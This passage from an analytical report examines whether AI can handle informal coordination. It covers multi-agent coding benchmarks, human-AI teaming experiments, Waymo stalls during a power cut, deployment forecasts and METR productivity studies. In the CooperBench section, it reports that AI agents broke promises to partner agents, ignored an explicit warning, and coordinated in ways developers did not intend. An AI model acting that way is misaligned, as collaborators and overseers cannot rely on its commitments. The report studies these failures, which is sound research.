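| Player and responsive signals in Box's simulation | Outdated optimiser | Missing data | None |
| Amazon's storing robots | Physical difficulty | Outdated optimiser | None |

The table leaves out Kroger's closed warehouses because there is no evidence that the robots did the work worse than people. It also leaves out the Atlanta simulation without paper flight strips, which showed no clear loss and so counts against the claim.

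In the three weak cases, the Dutch controllers, British signallers and Amazon managers described real difficulties in working with software, but nobody measured how much the service lost because of them. ARS raised scores in the one experiment that tested it. In Bangkok, researchers did measure a loss, and the officers really were coordinating with one another, but the officers were compared with a fixed plan that couldn't adjust to the traffic.

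London and the Super Mario game come closest to passing the test the claim implies, because in both cases most of the lost performance returned while the machine stayed much the same. In London, performance recovered once staff could correct the computer again, though managers also made other changes. In the game, it recovered as people got used to their new partner.

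## How well do current AI systems coordinate?

Older automation had no way to receive much of what people told one another, such as a London ambulance crew's radio message about traffic or a phone call about a jammed train door. AI can now read a note, listen to a call and ask a question, so the failures of older automation are weak evidence about what AI can do. But receiving a message is only part of coordination. An AI dispatcher could understand that a crew was stuck and still assign it the next patient, or promise a colleague an ambulance and then send it elsewhere.

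To find out how well AI coordinates, researchers would have to give people and AI the same information and the same job, one in which each participant's choices affect what the others can do. They would then measure how well the whole group does, both during disruptions and on quiet days. The AI already in control rooms provides little evidence of this kind, because the FAA's planning tool only makes recommendations and AI call-takers mostly handle non-emergency calls. Most of the evidence comes from experiments and from benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks for scoring AI models.

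### What AI benchmarks leave out

Barres and colleagues distinguish between the technical and organizational difficulty of a task. Technical difficulty is how hard the task is for someone who already has the goal, the information and the authority to do it. Organizational difficulty arises when the worker has to get these from other people.

In one example, a human resources employee has to work out staff members' service dates (the dates from which a company counts their years of employment) after a merger. The answer may depend on a handbook, the merger agreement, an outside consultant, a benefits administrator and former employees. Suppose one woman worked for the smaller company for three years, left, and came back in 2018. The handbook counts from her latest hiring date, 2018, but the merger agreement gives credit for earlier service, which moves the date back to 2015.

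The subtraction is easy, but it is hard to discover that the two documents conflict, find out which one applies, and get the old employment records from an administrator who may not be allowed to share them. A benchmark that supplied the records and stated which document applied would test only the subtraction.

Barres and colleagues divide organizational difficulty into six dimensions. The table applies each one to the merger, with some invented details, and shows how many of the 522 benchmarks they examined include it.

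| Dimension | What it covers | In the merger | Benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task interdependence | How the task depends on other work | Payroll can't calculate pensions until the dates are settled | 19 |
| Information structure | Who has the relevant knowledge | The documents conflict, and the administrator has the records | 66 |
| Authority structure | Who may decide, approve or overrule | A manager has to approve access to the records | 27 |
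| Temporal structure | When things have to happen, and in what order | The consultant has to reply before the deadline | 34 |
| Incentive structure | Whether people want the same outcome | Staff gain from earlier dates, which cost the company more | 44 |
| Environmental dynamism | Whether conditions change during the work | Lawyers amend the agreement halfway through | 45 |

The 522 benchmarks came from two industry indices, papers that major conferences had singled out, and the reports that AI companies publish with new models. Only 118 of them (23%) were described as including any of the six dimensions in their tasks, environment or grading, and about half of those included just one. The share rose from one of 49 benchmarks published before 2023 to 42 of 129 (33%) published in 2026. Part of the increase reflects changes in what the indices track.

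The benchmarks give the least coverage to the features of work that matter most for informal coordination. Thirteen involved reciprocal interdependence, where workers must adjust to one another, and only two involved tacit knowledge, which people can't easily put into words. A model could therefore score highly on nearly all of these benchmarks without having to adjust to a colleague.

The language model Claude Opus 5.5 did the coding and had to support each label with a quotation from the benchmark's paper. This guards against invented labels but can miss difficulties that the paper doesn't describe. Two of the four researchers work at Mercor, a company that supplies experts to train and test AI models, so their employer could benefit from demand for new kinds of benchmark. The 23% figure should therefore be treated as approximate, but the true figure would have to be far higher to change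 the conclusion. Suitable tests do exist, since 77% of the 523 conference benchmarks that involved organizations or games included at least one of the dimensions.

### When two agents do worse than one

*CooperBench* is one of the most direct tests of coordination between AI agents, which are models that can take actions such as editing files and running programs. Two agents each add a different feature to the same software. They can message each other at any time, but they work on separate copies and can't see each other's changes. At the end, software merges the two copies and tests both features. The 652 tasks use real open-source projects, and the features are compatible but often require changes to the same code.

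Pairs of agents running GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5, two models from 2025, succeeded about 25% of the time, roughly half the rate of a single agent that added both features itself.

In *CooperBench*, pairs of agents that could communicate did not succeed significantly more often than pairs that couldn't, even though they spent up to a fifth of their steps on messages. Messages did help agents avoid editing the same lines. When an agent sent a plan in its first turn, the edits conflicted in 29% of cases, compared with 52% otherwise. But agreeing on where to edit is easier than agreeing on what the code should do. In one case, two agents divided up the lines successfully and still failed because they never discussed which values their code should use.

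The researchers examined 50 failures for causes. In 42% of them, one agent had clearly explained its plan and the other proceeded as if that work wasn't happening. In 32%, an agent didn't do what it had promised. The remaining 26% were communication failures, such as unanswered questions. Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026) describes an agent that warned its partner not to add a certain section because their two versions would conflict. The partner replied that it would add the complete section, including the first agent's part.

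London's computer never received the crews' explanations, but this agent received a clear warning in English and didn't adjust to it. Giving a machine access to informal messages may therefore remove one cause of poor coordination without ensuring that the machine acts on what it receives.

Larger teams did worse still. On 46 of the tasks, success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. Some decline was inevitable, because each extra agent has its own feature, which might fail. If every agent succeeded independently with probability p, a team of n would succeed with probability:

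pⁿ

The result for two agents implies that p is about 0.83, which predicts 57% for three agents and 47% for four. The actual results were well below both predictions, which suggests that the agents interfered with one another more as their number grew, although 46 tasks is a small sample. The comparison is also with a single agent, not with human programmers, who might struggle too if they couldn't see each other's work.

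### Rules that software enforces

Later work found faults in the benchmark and a way to recover most of the lost performance. *Relic* (Du, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) excluded 183 of the 652 tasks as broken. If no agent could pass those tasks, the original success rates were too low for both single agents and pairs, but the ratio between them would stay the same. On 47 valid tasks with a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, a single agent solved 26 and an ordinary pair still solved only half as many, 13.

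With Relic, a system that lets agents turn a recurring problem into a rule that software enforces, a pair using the same model solved 28. In one project, agents kept breaking one another's work by changing an *interface*, a part of a program that other parts rely on. They adopted a rule that any agent that changed an interface had to check it against the written specification and supply current test results before merging. A team of eight agents without Relic had accepted 168 code changes on the same project but merged only two bundles of changes into the main program. The team with Relic accepted 118 changes and merged 76 bundles.

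The difference between 28 tasks solved and 26 is too small to show that the pair was better than one agent. The improvement from 13 to 28 is much harder to attribute to chance. Pairs using Relic solved 79% of all 469 valid tasks, compared with 59% for the best earlier system of equal partners and 74% for the best earlier one with a leader. But the 47-task comparison is fairer because every system in it used the same model.

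Enforcing rules seems to help agents more than rules alone. Du and colleagues gave new agents a set of rules that earlier agents had developed. The new agents passed 25% of tests without the rules, 35% when they could read them, and 41% when software also enforced them. The benefit of enforcement is uncertain and could plausibly be anywhere from less than 1 percentage point to about 16.

Relic improves coordination by making it more formal. That supports the objection that designers can often replace informal coordination instead of teaching it to a machine. But a program can wait while someone checks a proposed change, so Relic's results may not carry over to work that leaves no time for such checks, such as treating a patient in cardiac arrest.

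### When a team of agents helps

Some tasks suit teams of AI agents much better than others. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with teams of up to four on six kinds of task, giving both the same total computing budget. The teams' results ranged from 81% better than a single agent's to 70% worse. The average difference across all tasks and team types was almost exactly zero.

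Teams of agents did best at financial research, where different agents could study regulation, company filings and operations before a coordinator combined their findings. They did worst at crafting objects in the video game Minecraft. A single agent could look up a recipe, move the materials and make the object in three steps. Teams assigned separate agents to look up the recipe and check the materials, although the lookup was instant and every agent could already see the materials. In Thompson's terms, the research was mostly pooled work and the crafting was sequential, so splitting up the crafting added messages without saving time.

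| Task | Team | One agent succeeds | Team succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two features, one program | Pair, 2025 models | About 50% | 25% |
| The same, on 47 valid tasks | Pair, Claude Opus 4.6 | 55% | 28% |
| The same 47 tasks, with enforced rules | Pair, Claude Opus 4.6 | 55% | 60% |
| Building and repairing software, with enforced rules | Eight agents, average of three models | 8% | 20% |
| Financial research | Team with a coordinator, average of nine models | 35% | 63% |
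| Crafting in Minecraft | Team with a coordinator, average of nine models | 57% | 28% |

In the fourth row, teams clearly outperformed the single agent, with or without enforced rules. An ordinary team of eight agents met 16% of the software requirements, about twice the single agent's rate, but used 13 times as much text as the single agent. The team with enforced rules met 20% and used only about twice as much.

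Kim and colleagues also found that adding agents tended to lower performance when a single agent already succeeded more than about 45% of the time. *TeamBench* (2026), which assigns agents separate roles, found a similar pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained 20 percentage points from working in a team, while Claude Opus 4.7, the strongest model in the test, gained only about two, from 35.6% to 37.8%. Some of this pattern may be luck, because a model that happens to do badly when tested alone will usually do better the next time, with or without teammates.

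Stronger models seem to cope better with larger teams in at least one setting. *CoCoBench* (2026) tests how well models plan tasks for several agents with bodies, such as robots. Average success across all the models fell from 48.8% with two agents to 43.1% with four, but stronger models, such as GPT-5.6 Sol (84.8% overall), stayed fairly stable. Models coordinated better when one decision-maker could see everything that the agents saw, an arrangement that also benefits driverless metros. Messages between separate decision-makers made up only part of the difference.

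AI has also done well at working with unfamiliar partners. *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (2026) tested agents on cooperative games whose players had not practised together. The agents set new records in every tested version of Overcooked V2, a cooking game, and Yokai, which also tests memory. Results were mixed in Hanabi, a card game in which players see everyone's cards but their own and can give only limited hints. The agents did worse than specialized programs on the main measures, but better when they played with one particular bot. Weaker models scored lower, so the ability may be recent.

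These games have fixed rules and few possible moves, which makes a partner easier to predict than a programmer who can rewrite any line. The strong results show that AI agents can adapt to one another, but the *CooperBench* failures show that they don't do so reliably. Large groups of agents have also coordinated in ways their developers did not intend.

### People who work with AI

Experiments that pair people with AI have had more favourable results. In one at Procter & Gamble, one person with AI roughly matched a two-person team. But that experiment doesn't show how AI would fit into a group where what several people do next depends on the AI.

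Ju and Aral (2026), in *Collaborating with AI Agents*, came closer to testing AI as a teammate. They randomly assigned 2,234 people to make advertisements for a think tank with either another person or an AI agent. The AI could do everything in the shared workspace that a person could, including chatting, rewriting text and choosing images. The teams made 11,024 advertisements, which were then rated by people and tested on the social network X, where they appeared about five million times.

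Teams with AI produced 50% more advertisements per worker than all-human teams. If only the humans count as workers, one person with AI produced about three-quarters as many advertisements as two people. That is a large gain for an employer who pays by the hour, but it doesn't mean the AI replaced a whole colleague. The teams with AI wrote better text, the all-human teams made better images, and both did about equally well overall in the trial on X. The advertisements made with AI were also more like one another.

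People working with AI sent 25% more messages about the task and 18% fewer social ones, handed over 17% more of the work, and made 62% fewer edits to the text themselves. Among teams with AI, those that sent more social messages tended to produce worse advertisements. In the Super Mario experiment, by contrast, AI players made teams less sociable and performance temporarily fell. The results may differ because partners editing an advertisement can read each other's work before responding, while players who share a crowded screen have to anticipate one another.

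### Driverless cars at dark signals

Driverless cars have to coordinate with people who can't stop to exchange messages. When traffic lights fail, drivers are supposed to take turns, but in heavy traffic they also creep forward, hesitate and wave one another through. A driverless car has to interpret these signals, and it has no driver to wave back.

The San Francisco power cut of 20 December 2025 tested robotaxis' coordination on a large scale. Fortune (2025) describes videos of Waymo cars that stopped at dark signals with their hazard lights blinking, and others that stopped in the middle of a junction, forcing drivers to swerve around them. According to SFCTA, more than 1,500 robotaxis stalled at junctions or in traffic lanes, and people had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. At least three cars obstructed emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters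 on the way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the power cut.

Fortune reported that Waymo had hundreds of cars in the city, so the figure of 1,500 may count some cars more than once. The cars crossed 7,000 dark signals that day, nearly five for every reported stall. Most crossings therefore probably went well, but a car stuck for half an hour can delay far more people than a successful crossing helps. Nobody seems to have counted how often human drivers blocked the same junctions.

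Waymo attributes the cars' failure mainly to the backlog of requests to its remote staff. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) adds that the power cut also knocked out mobile phone networks, which may have cut some cars off from the staff. Smart Cities Dive quotes Waymo's explanation that a car can ask for confirmation "to ensure it makes the safest choice". It is unclear from this explanation whether the cars were unsure about the dead signals or about what other drivers would do, and only the second would be a problem of informal coordination.

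Waymo gave its cars information about power cuts. It told a city hearing in March 2026 that it had also adjusted its driving software, given its emergency hotline staff more training, and introduced a system for dealing with the most urgent problems first. These changes address the backlog directly and may well prevent a repeat of the failure.

Other failures followed in 2026, with different causes. Waymo cars ran out of charge and blocked traffic in San Francisco over the Fourth of July holiday, according to *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4* (Popa, 2026). *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026) reports that the company suspended service in the city on 18 November after several cars could not get through flooded streets and caused traffic jams. The day before, state regulators had barred its cars from California's freeways after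 a series of safety incidents, according to *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service Across Bay Area as Powerful Storm Floods Streets* (Focal News, 2026).

The recall that same month partly concerned junctions where people direct traffic by hand. This makes it more relevant to whether a car can understand a gesture than the flat batteries and floods, which have little bearing on that question. Nearly a year after the power cut, Waymo was still correcting how its cars behaved at such junctions, where coordination is most informal.

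The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) reports that Waymo was expanding to 15 American cities and that its cars kept meeting situations they weren't prepared for. A larger fleet can have more incidents even if each car becomes more reliable, so these incidents don't show that the cars are getting worse. A fair comparison would use incidents per mile driven.

Crash rates leave out delays, so even a low one would not show that driverless cars coordinate well. A car that stops in a junction may hit nothing and still delay an ambulance for 40 minutes. To measure such delays against those caused by human drivers, a city would need to know how long each blocked traffic under the same conditions. At the March hearing, Waymo declined to say how long its cars had blocked traffic or how many remote operators it had for each car.

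## What do the cases imply for forecasts of AI deployment?

The number of remote operators per robotaxi matters to forecasters because a taxi without a driver may still need people. Someone who predicts that AI will "replace" drivers or dispatchers by 2030 could mean any of four milestones, which may be decades apart. The table shows what each would mean for ambulance dispatch.

| Date | In ambulance dispatch |
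|---|---|
| AI can do the task | A program recognizes cardiac arrests at least as well as a dispatcher does |
| AI improves the whole service | More patients get the right help in time |
| Services adopt AI | Most control rooms use it on live calls |
| Services can do without people | A control room could send its staff home without getting worse results |

AI can be capable of a task without yet improving the service, as in Copenhagen, where its alerts did not significantly help dispatchers. Organizations can also adopt automation before it works reliably, as London's ambulance managers did with automatic dispatch in 1992. Even when automation works, staff may remain for decades. Victoria line trains have driven themselves since 1968 but still have a member of staff in the cab.

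### How coordination can cancel a speed-up

Suppose it takes 100 minutes to arrange a patient's transfer between hospitals. Execution, such as filling in forms and planning the route, takes 20 minutes. Coordination, such as reaching the ward, agreeing a time with the other hospital and finding a crew, takes the other 80. An AI that does the execution ten times as fast cuts those 20 minutes to 2, which saves 18% of the total. But the saving disappears if coordination time rises by only 22.5%, which would happen if staff spent 18 more minutes checking the AI's plan with one another.

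If execution took 80 minutes and coordination 20, the same AI would save 72 minutes. Coordination time would have to rise by 360% to cancel that saving.

In general, let e be the share of time spent on execution, k the speed-up, and g the proportional rise in coordination time. The new time, as a share of the old, is:

e/k + (1 − e)(1 + g)

The AI saves nothing when:

g = e(1 − 1/k)/(1 − e)

| Execution's share of the job | Time saved by a tenfold speed-up | Rise in coordination time that cancels it |
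|---|---|---|
| 20% | 18% | 22.5% |
| 30% | 27% | about 39% |
| 50% | 45% | 90% |
| 80% | 72% | 360% |

When g is zero, this is Amdahl's law, which computer scientists use to calculate how much speeding up one component speeds up a whole program. Even an infinitely fast AI would save only 20 minutes in the first example. Software development may be close to the 30% row, since Dubach (2026), in a personal blog post, puts writing code at 25–35% of the work.

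But g can also be negative. If the AI also halved the coordination time, the transfer would take 42 minutes. Much of the disagreement about deployment is therefore about whether AI will increase or reduce coordination. In Ju and Aral's advertising experiment, people working with AI sent more messages about the task but still produced more advertisements per person, as expected when execution is a large part of the job.

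The formula assumes that the steps happen one after another and that every minute matters equally. In a busy control room, small changes matter more. In the earlier queue model, if staff start out busy 95% of the time and each job then takes 18% less time, the mean time in the system falls from 20 units to about 3.7. If coordination time instead rises by 30%, each job takes 6% longer than before the AI was introduced, so staff can't keep up and the backlog grows for as long as demand stays at that level.

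### The case for slow diffusion

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists, expect AI to transform the economy over decades. Their *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, separates the invention of AI methods from the development of products, the decision to use them, and their spread through society. Narayanan's slides of the same title give language models as an example of a method and an AI code editor as a product built on one. The argument for slow diffusion allows for rapid improvement in AI methods, because people still have to build products, test them and change how they work.

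Their strongest evidence comes from work where mistakes are dangerous. They had earlier compiled about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting who will commit a crime. Most relied on simple, decades-old statistical techniques. One reason is that complex models are hard to test for every situation in which they will be used. A tool from the health software company Epic seemed accurate at predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so the tool was partly detecting that staff had noticed the illness. This inflated its measured accuracy in tests.

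Informal coordination strengthens the case that AI will spread slowly. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that organizations leave much of their knowledge unwritten, so AI may have to learn it separately in each one. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned chess in hours by playing against itself, but self-driving cars needed more than two decades because developers could not safely let them learn from unlimited mistakes on real roads. An AI dispatcher would face the same restriction, and what it learned in London might not apply in Leeds.

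This view implies that controllers and dispatchers will use AI as a tool for a long time before it replaces them. Warehouses could automate faster because a dropped parcel does little harm. The FAA's planning tool is a partial counterexample, since the agency extended it nationwide 50 days after its launch. But the tool only gives advice, and a service can adopt an advisory tool much faster than it can hand over control. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critique, accepts that diffusion can be slow in safety-critical work but argues that Narayanan and Kapoor understate AI's impact.

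### The case for fast progress

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects AI to become capable of most office work much sooner. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead et al., 2026) forecasts that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. The term refers roughly to AI good enough that an AI company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. The update also gives a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

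Lifland and colleagues' main evidence is an investigation by METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI can do. METR spent 11 weeks studying the AI company Anthropic and interviewed about 15 employees (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and tentatively credited AI with about 80% of the acceleration. From this, Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI alone sped up progress by a factor of about 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had implied less than a 4% chance of such a speedup by November.

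Lorica notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Outsiders also can't fully check it, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses. Still, Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic has already passed its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration", which is progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much.

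The group's record gives some reason for caution. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace in their scenario *AI 2027*, which they later raised to about 75%. But more cautious forecasts have also been wrong. In Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), Ajeya Cotra judged that her January software forecasts were already much too conservative by February. And in the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median date for AI that can replace a company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028.

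These are forecasts of what AI will be able to do, so they apply mainly to the earliest of the four dates. AI research is also unusually easy to automate in one respect, because a company controls its own computers and can repeat a failed experiment, whereas a dispatcher can't redo the response to a cardiac arrest.

But fast progress could also shorten the later stages. A very capable AI could study recordings from a control room and find practices that staff never think to mention. It could write a missing connection between two programs, like the one whose absence left Thameslink signallers making changes by hand, and test it in a simulator overnight. If AI became better than top experts at nearly everything, automatic dispatch would depend only on access to information, reliable equipment, and permission to act.

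### The case for rebuilding the work

A company doesn't have to teach a machine to understand informal signals, such as a wave, if it can rearrange the work so that nobody needs them. Metros did this with platform doors, and Amazon did it with robots that bring shelves to people. Those who expect companies to do the same elsewhere think that much informal coordination will disappear before AI learns it.

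Electricity is the best-known precedent. Factory owners gained little at first from electric motors. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, the large gains came only when owners rearranged their factories around production lines and changed how they organized and hired workers. Nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, the benefits still hardly appeared in productivity statistics. Narayanan and Kapoor take this as evidence that diffusion takes decades. But it also means a forecaster who judged electricity by its performance in old factories would have underestimated it.

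New companies may not have to wait for old ones to change. A software start-up can require written records and automatic tests from its first day, so that AI agents don't depend on what someone said in a corridor. If it works much faster as a result, it can take customers from an established company that hasn't reorganized.

Redesigning a site to suit automation works best where one owner controls it. A port can fence off its yard, but a city can't easily remove pedestrians from a crossroads, and an ambulance service can't control how a panicking caller behaves. Kroger's warehouses show that even a redesigned system can be a bad investment where there are too few orders to cover its cost.

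The table gives what each view implies for the settings studied here.

| Setting | Slow diffusion | Fast AI progress | Rebuilt work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road junctions | Gradual change, city by city | AI may soon time signals and read gestures better | Fast on separated roads, slow on mixed streets |
| Rail | Staff remain on most main lines for decades | Better rescheduling within a few years | New metros first, old main lines last |
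| Air traffic control | AI advises and controllers decide | AI may be able to do the work before 2028 | Digital messages replace much of the radio |
| Warehouses | Faster than in safety-critical work | Planning improves sooner than robot hands | Fast in new buildings with enough orders |
| Emergency dispatch | Routine calls first | AI may be able to do the work before 2028 | Hard, because callers are outside the service's control |

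These views conflict less than they seem to. AI could be able to control air traffic in 2028 while people still do it in 2040. The views do conflict over whether very capable AI would speed up testing, redesign and adoption.

### What METR's studies of programmers add

Software developers have adopted AI earlier and more widely than most workers, and METR has repeatedly tried to measure how much it helps them. In an early 2025 trial, 16 experienced developers worked on their own open-source projects, and the researchers randomly decided for each task whether to allow AI. The developers took 19% longer on tasks where AI was allowed, with a plausible range of 2% to 39%.

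That result is now out of date. METR (2026) describes a follow-up that began in August 2025 with newer tools and 57 developers, ten of them from the original trial. The returning developers took 18% less time with AI (with an uncertainty range from 38% less to 9% more), and the new ones took 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more). Both ranges include zero. A later analysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), estimated speed-ups of 5% to 25%, depending on the context.

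The true benefit was probably larger, because the developers who liked AI most were the hardest to study. Between 30% and 50% of participants withheld some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One finished none of the tasks for which AI was forbidden. METR therefore considers the new data very weak evidence about the size of the improvement. A similar problem could arise in control rooms, because once dispatchers are used to a program, a service may struggle to find out how well they would do without it.

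Surveys avoid this problem but rely on people's impressions. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers how much AI helped them. The median respondent reported working three times as fast, but the median estimates of the value they produced were only 1.4 to 2 times what it would have been without AI. People may use AI to quickly make things they would otherwise have considered not worth making, such as interactive charts. An ambulance service could likewise process calls faster without helping more patients.

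Even the lower estimates may be too high. Developers in the early-2025 trial overestimated AI's benefit by about 40 percentage points. METR also looked closely at seven people who reported at least a tenfold gain on two or more measures of value. It could see the public work of only two, and was confident that both had overstated their gains. This matters for the AI Futures Project too, because in August 2026 Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, named the speed-up of software engineers as their favourite basis for forecasting coding automation. The November update acknowledges that self-reports may be too optimistic.

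### Does messy work hold AI back?

METR's other main measure is the *time horizon*. A model with a two-hour time horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) found that the time horizon of leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

They also checked whether the trend applied to "messier" work by scoring tasks on 16 features that make real work harder, such as a changing environment, mistakes that can't be undone, and a need for real-time coordination. Each extra point on this scale lowered the success rate by about 8 percentage points, after allowing for task length. But AI improved at about the same pace on messier and tidier tasks. On tasks that take people less than an hour, success rose by about 40 percentage points in both groups between January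 2023 and May 2025.

These figures allow a rough estimate of how long messiness delays AI. Success rates rose 40 points in 28 months, or about 1.4 points a month. At that rate, one extra point of messiness delayed AI by about six months, and a task that was five points messier would have become feasible more than two years later. This suggests that messiness delays AI but doesn't stop it, though the estimate of the delay is only approximate because success rates can't keep rising at a constant rate and AI may now be improving faster.

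The tasks were still much less messy than work in a control room. They averaged 3.2 points out of 16 for messiness and none scored above 8, whereas writing a good research paper would score 9 to 15. None required cooperation with people or other AI agents. "Real-time coordination" could mean running several computer processes at once, which involves no colleagues. The study is therefore good evidence about messy work in general but poor evidence about informal coordination. Most of the benchmarks described earlier have the same gap.

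The kinds of messiness that slow people down may also differ from those that hinder a model. In one test, researchers gave files meaningless names and made the instructions vaguer. People took 53 minutes to find the answer instead of 24, but the model o1's success rate rose from 34% to 50%. The original instructions had given a slightly wrong name for the report, and the model often searched for that name and then guessed.

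A separate comparison shows the effect of local knowledge more directly. Outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix problems in METR's own software as the people who maintained it. One problem took the maintainers less than five minutes and a contractor more than an hour and a half, and AI failed at it in all 30 attempts. AI's success matched what one would expect from the contractors' times, not the maintainers'. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* accordingly compares its two-hour tasks with what a new employee or freelancer could do in two hours, which is a much lower baseline than the performance of a dispatcher who has worked in the same city for 20 years.

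METR's tests may become less useful for forecasts. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

### How far can old cases support a forecast?

It would be risky to conclude from London in 1992 or Bangkok in 1987 that AI will fail in similar places. Only two of the cases gave fairly strong evidence that lost coordination lowers performance, and one was a video game in which the loss lasted minutes.

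Selective reporting could also make failure look more common than it is. Suppose 10 of 100 automation projects fail, and people write about 90% of the failures but only 10% of the successes. They would describe nine failures and nine successes, so a reader would think half of all projects fail.

AI has overcome some of the limits of older automation, but other causes of failure remain. A manager can still launch a system without testing it under a heavy load, or remove the printed records that staff use to catch mistakes. The old cases are therefore better evidence about the gap between AI doing a task and improving a service than about when AI will be able to do the task.

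They can also mislead about adoption, because a service may keep people for reasons unrelated to their performance. Trains, which run on fixed tracks, are the clearest example. Fully driverless metros have existed for about three decades, including Tokyo's Yurikamome line, which opened in 1995. Yet drivers still operate most metro lines in cities such as New York and London, and nearly all main-line trains.

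One reason is that a metro rarely has a competitor that could automate and offer cheaper tickets. Labour agreements are another. The French magazine Capital reported that managers of the Paris metro had an unwritten agreement with unions, lasting 30 years, to automate no more than one line at a time. In the United States, a 1964 law requires transit agencies that accept federal grants to protect employees from ending up in worse jobs. In 1976 the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, noted that an agency could still cut jobs under this law, but only as the people in them retired or left. Old lines may also need new signalling, trains and platform doors before they can run without drivers.

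Someone who judged what machines can do by the number of drivers would therefore have underestimated automatic driving for decades. But workers' resistance can also contain useful information. American conductors did several jobs that Positive Train Control does not do, and a railway that dismissed their objections as self-interest might discover those jobs only after cutting the staff. Staff shortages, by contrast, may push an emergency centre to adopt AI before anyone knows whether it improves the service.

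### What a forecaster could watch

Better forecasts would draw on records from working services, several of which could be published now, including how often staff override the AI. A fall in that rate could mean either that the AI has improved or that staff have stopped checking it, so services would also have to record whether each override led to a better result, and separate ordinary conditions from unusual ones. At the car parts retailer, for instance, overrides led to a loss on average but to gains on newer products.

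Performance during disruptions matters at least as much as average performance. AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025) describes an experiment in which 450 nursing students and a dozen nurses judged ten past intensive-care cases with and without AI. When the AI's predictions were most accurate, they did 53–67% better than without it. When the predictions were most misleading, they did 96–120% worse. At the midpoints of these ranges, an AI could be badly misleading in a third of cases, highly accurate in the rest, and still improve average performance. A forecaster who saw only the average might expect rapid adoption just before a serious accident.

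Before-and-after data can show whether the whole service has improved, but they need a comparison with similar services that did not change. If A is the average response time in a service that adopted AI and B is the average in one that didn't, a simple estimate of AI's effect is:

(A after − A before) − (B after − B before)

Suppose ambulances in one city took 9 minutes before AI and 8 after, while those in a similar city without AI went from 9.5 minutes to 9. AI's estimated effect is half a minute, because times also fell by half a minute in the city without it. This estimate assumes that times in the two cities would otherwise have changed by the same amount, so it is more convincing if they moved together for several years beforehand.

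Forecasters should look at staffing in a service's worst hour to judge when it can do without people. If 1,000 robotaxis each need one minute of remote help an hour, about 17 operators could cover them. If a power cut raises that to ten minutes each, the company needs about 167. A company that reports only its average need for remote help might seem close to running without people when it is not.

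| What to record | What it helps to forecast | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Overrides, and whether they improved the result | When AI can do the task | Staff may have stopped checking |
| Results during storms, closures and surges | When AI improves the service | Serious disruptions are rare, so the data build up slowly |
| Service results before and after, with a comparison service | When AI improves the service | Managers often change other things at the same time |
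| Time staff spend coordinating | Whether faster execution will save time | Staff may not record informal conversations |
| Hours of AI use, and whether it advises or decides | When services adopt AI | A large number of users may hide light use |
| Peak staff per vehicle or call, including remote staff | When services can do without people | Contractors may not appear in the figures |
| Laws, labour agreements and replacement costs | When services adopt AI and cut staff | They say little about what AI can do |

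Forecasters could decide in advance which results would change their minds. If an AI dispatcher handled a busy city's calls for a year, including during a major storm, and patients waited no longer than in comparable cities, that would be strong evidence against the view that informal coordination will delay deployment for long. If AI kept passing its tests while control rooms needed just as many people at their busiest hour, forecasters should expect a longer gap between AI gaining a capability and services being able to run without staff.

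## What kind of human oversight works in these settings?

Many of the people who stay in an automated control room are there to watch the system, correct its mistakes and take over when it fails. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, explains why this can be harder than doing the whole job by hand. Designers who think operators are unreliable automate as much as they can, and leave operators the tasks they couldn't work out how to automate. Those are often the hardest tasks, such as handling faults nobody planned for.

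Supervisors also get less practice. When an experienced operator changes the setting of an industrial process, the output moves smoothly to its new level, whereas a beginner overshoots and has to keep correcting. An operator who has spent years watching a machine make these changes may perform like a beginner again.

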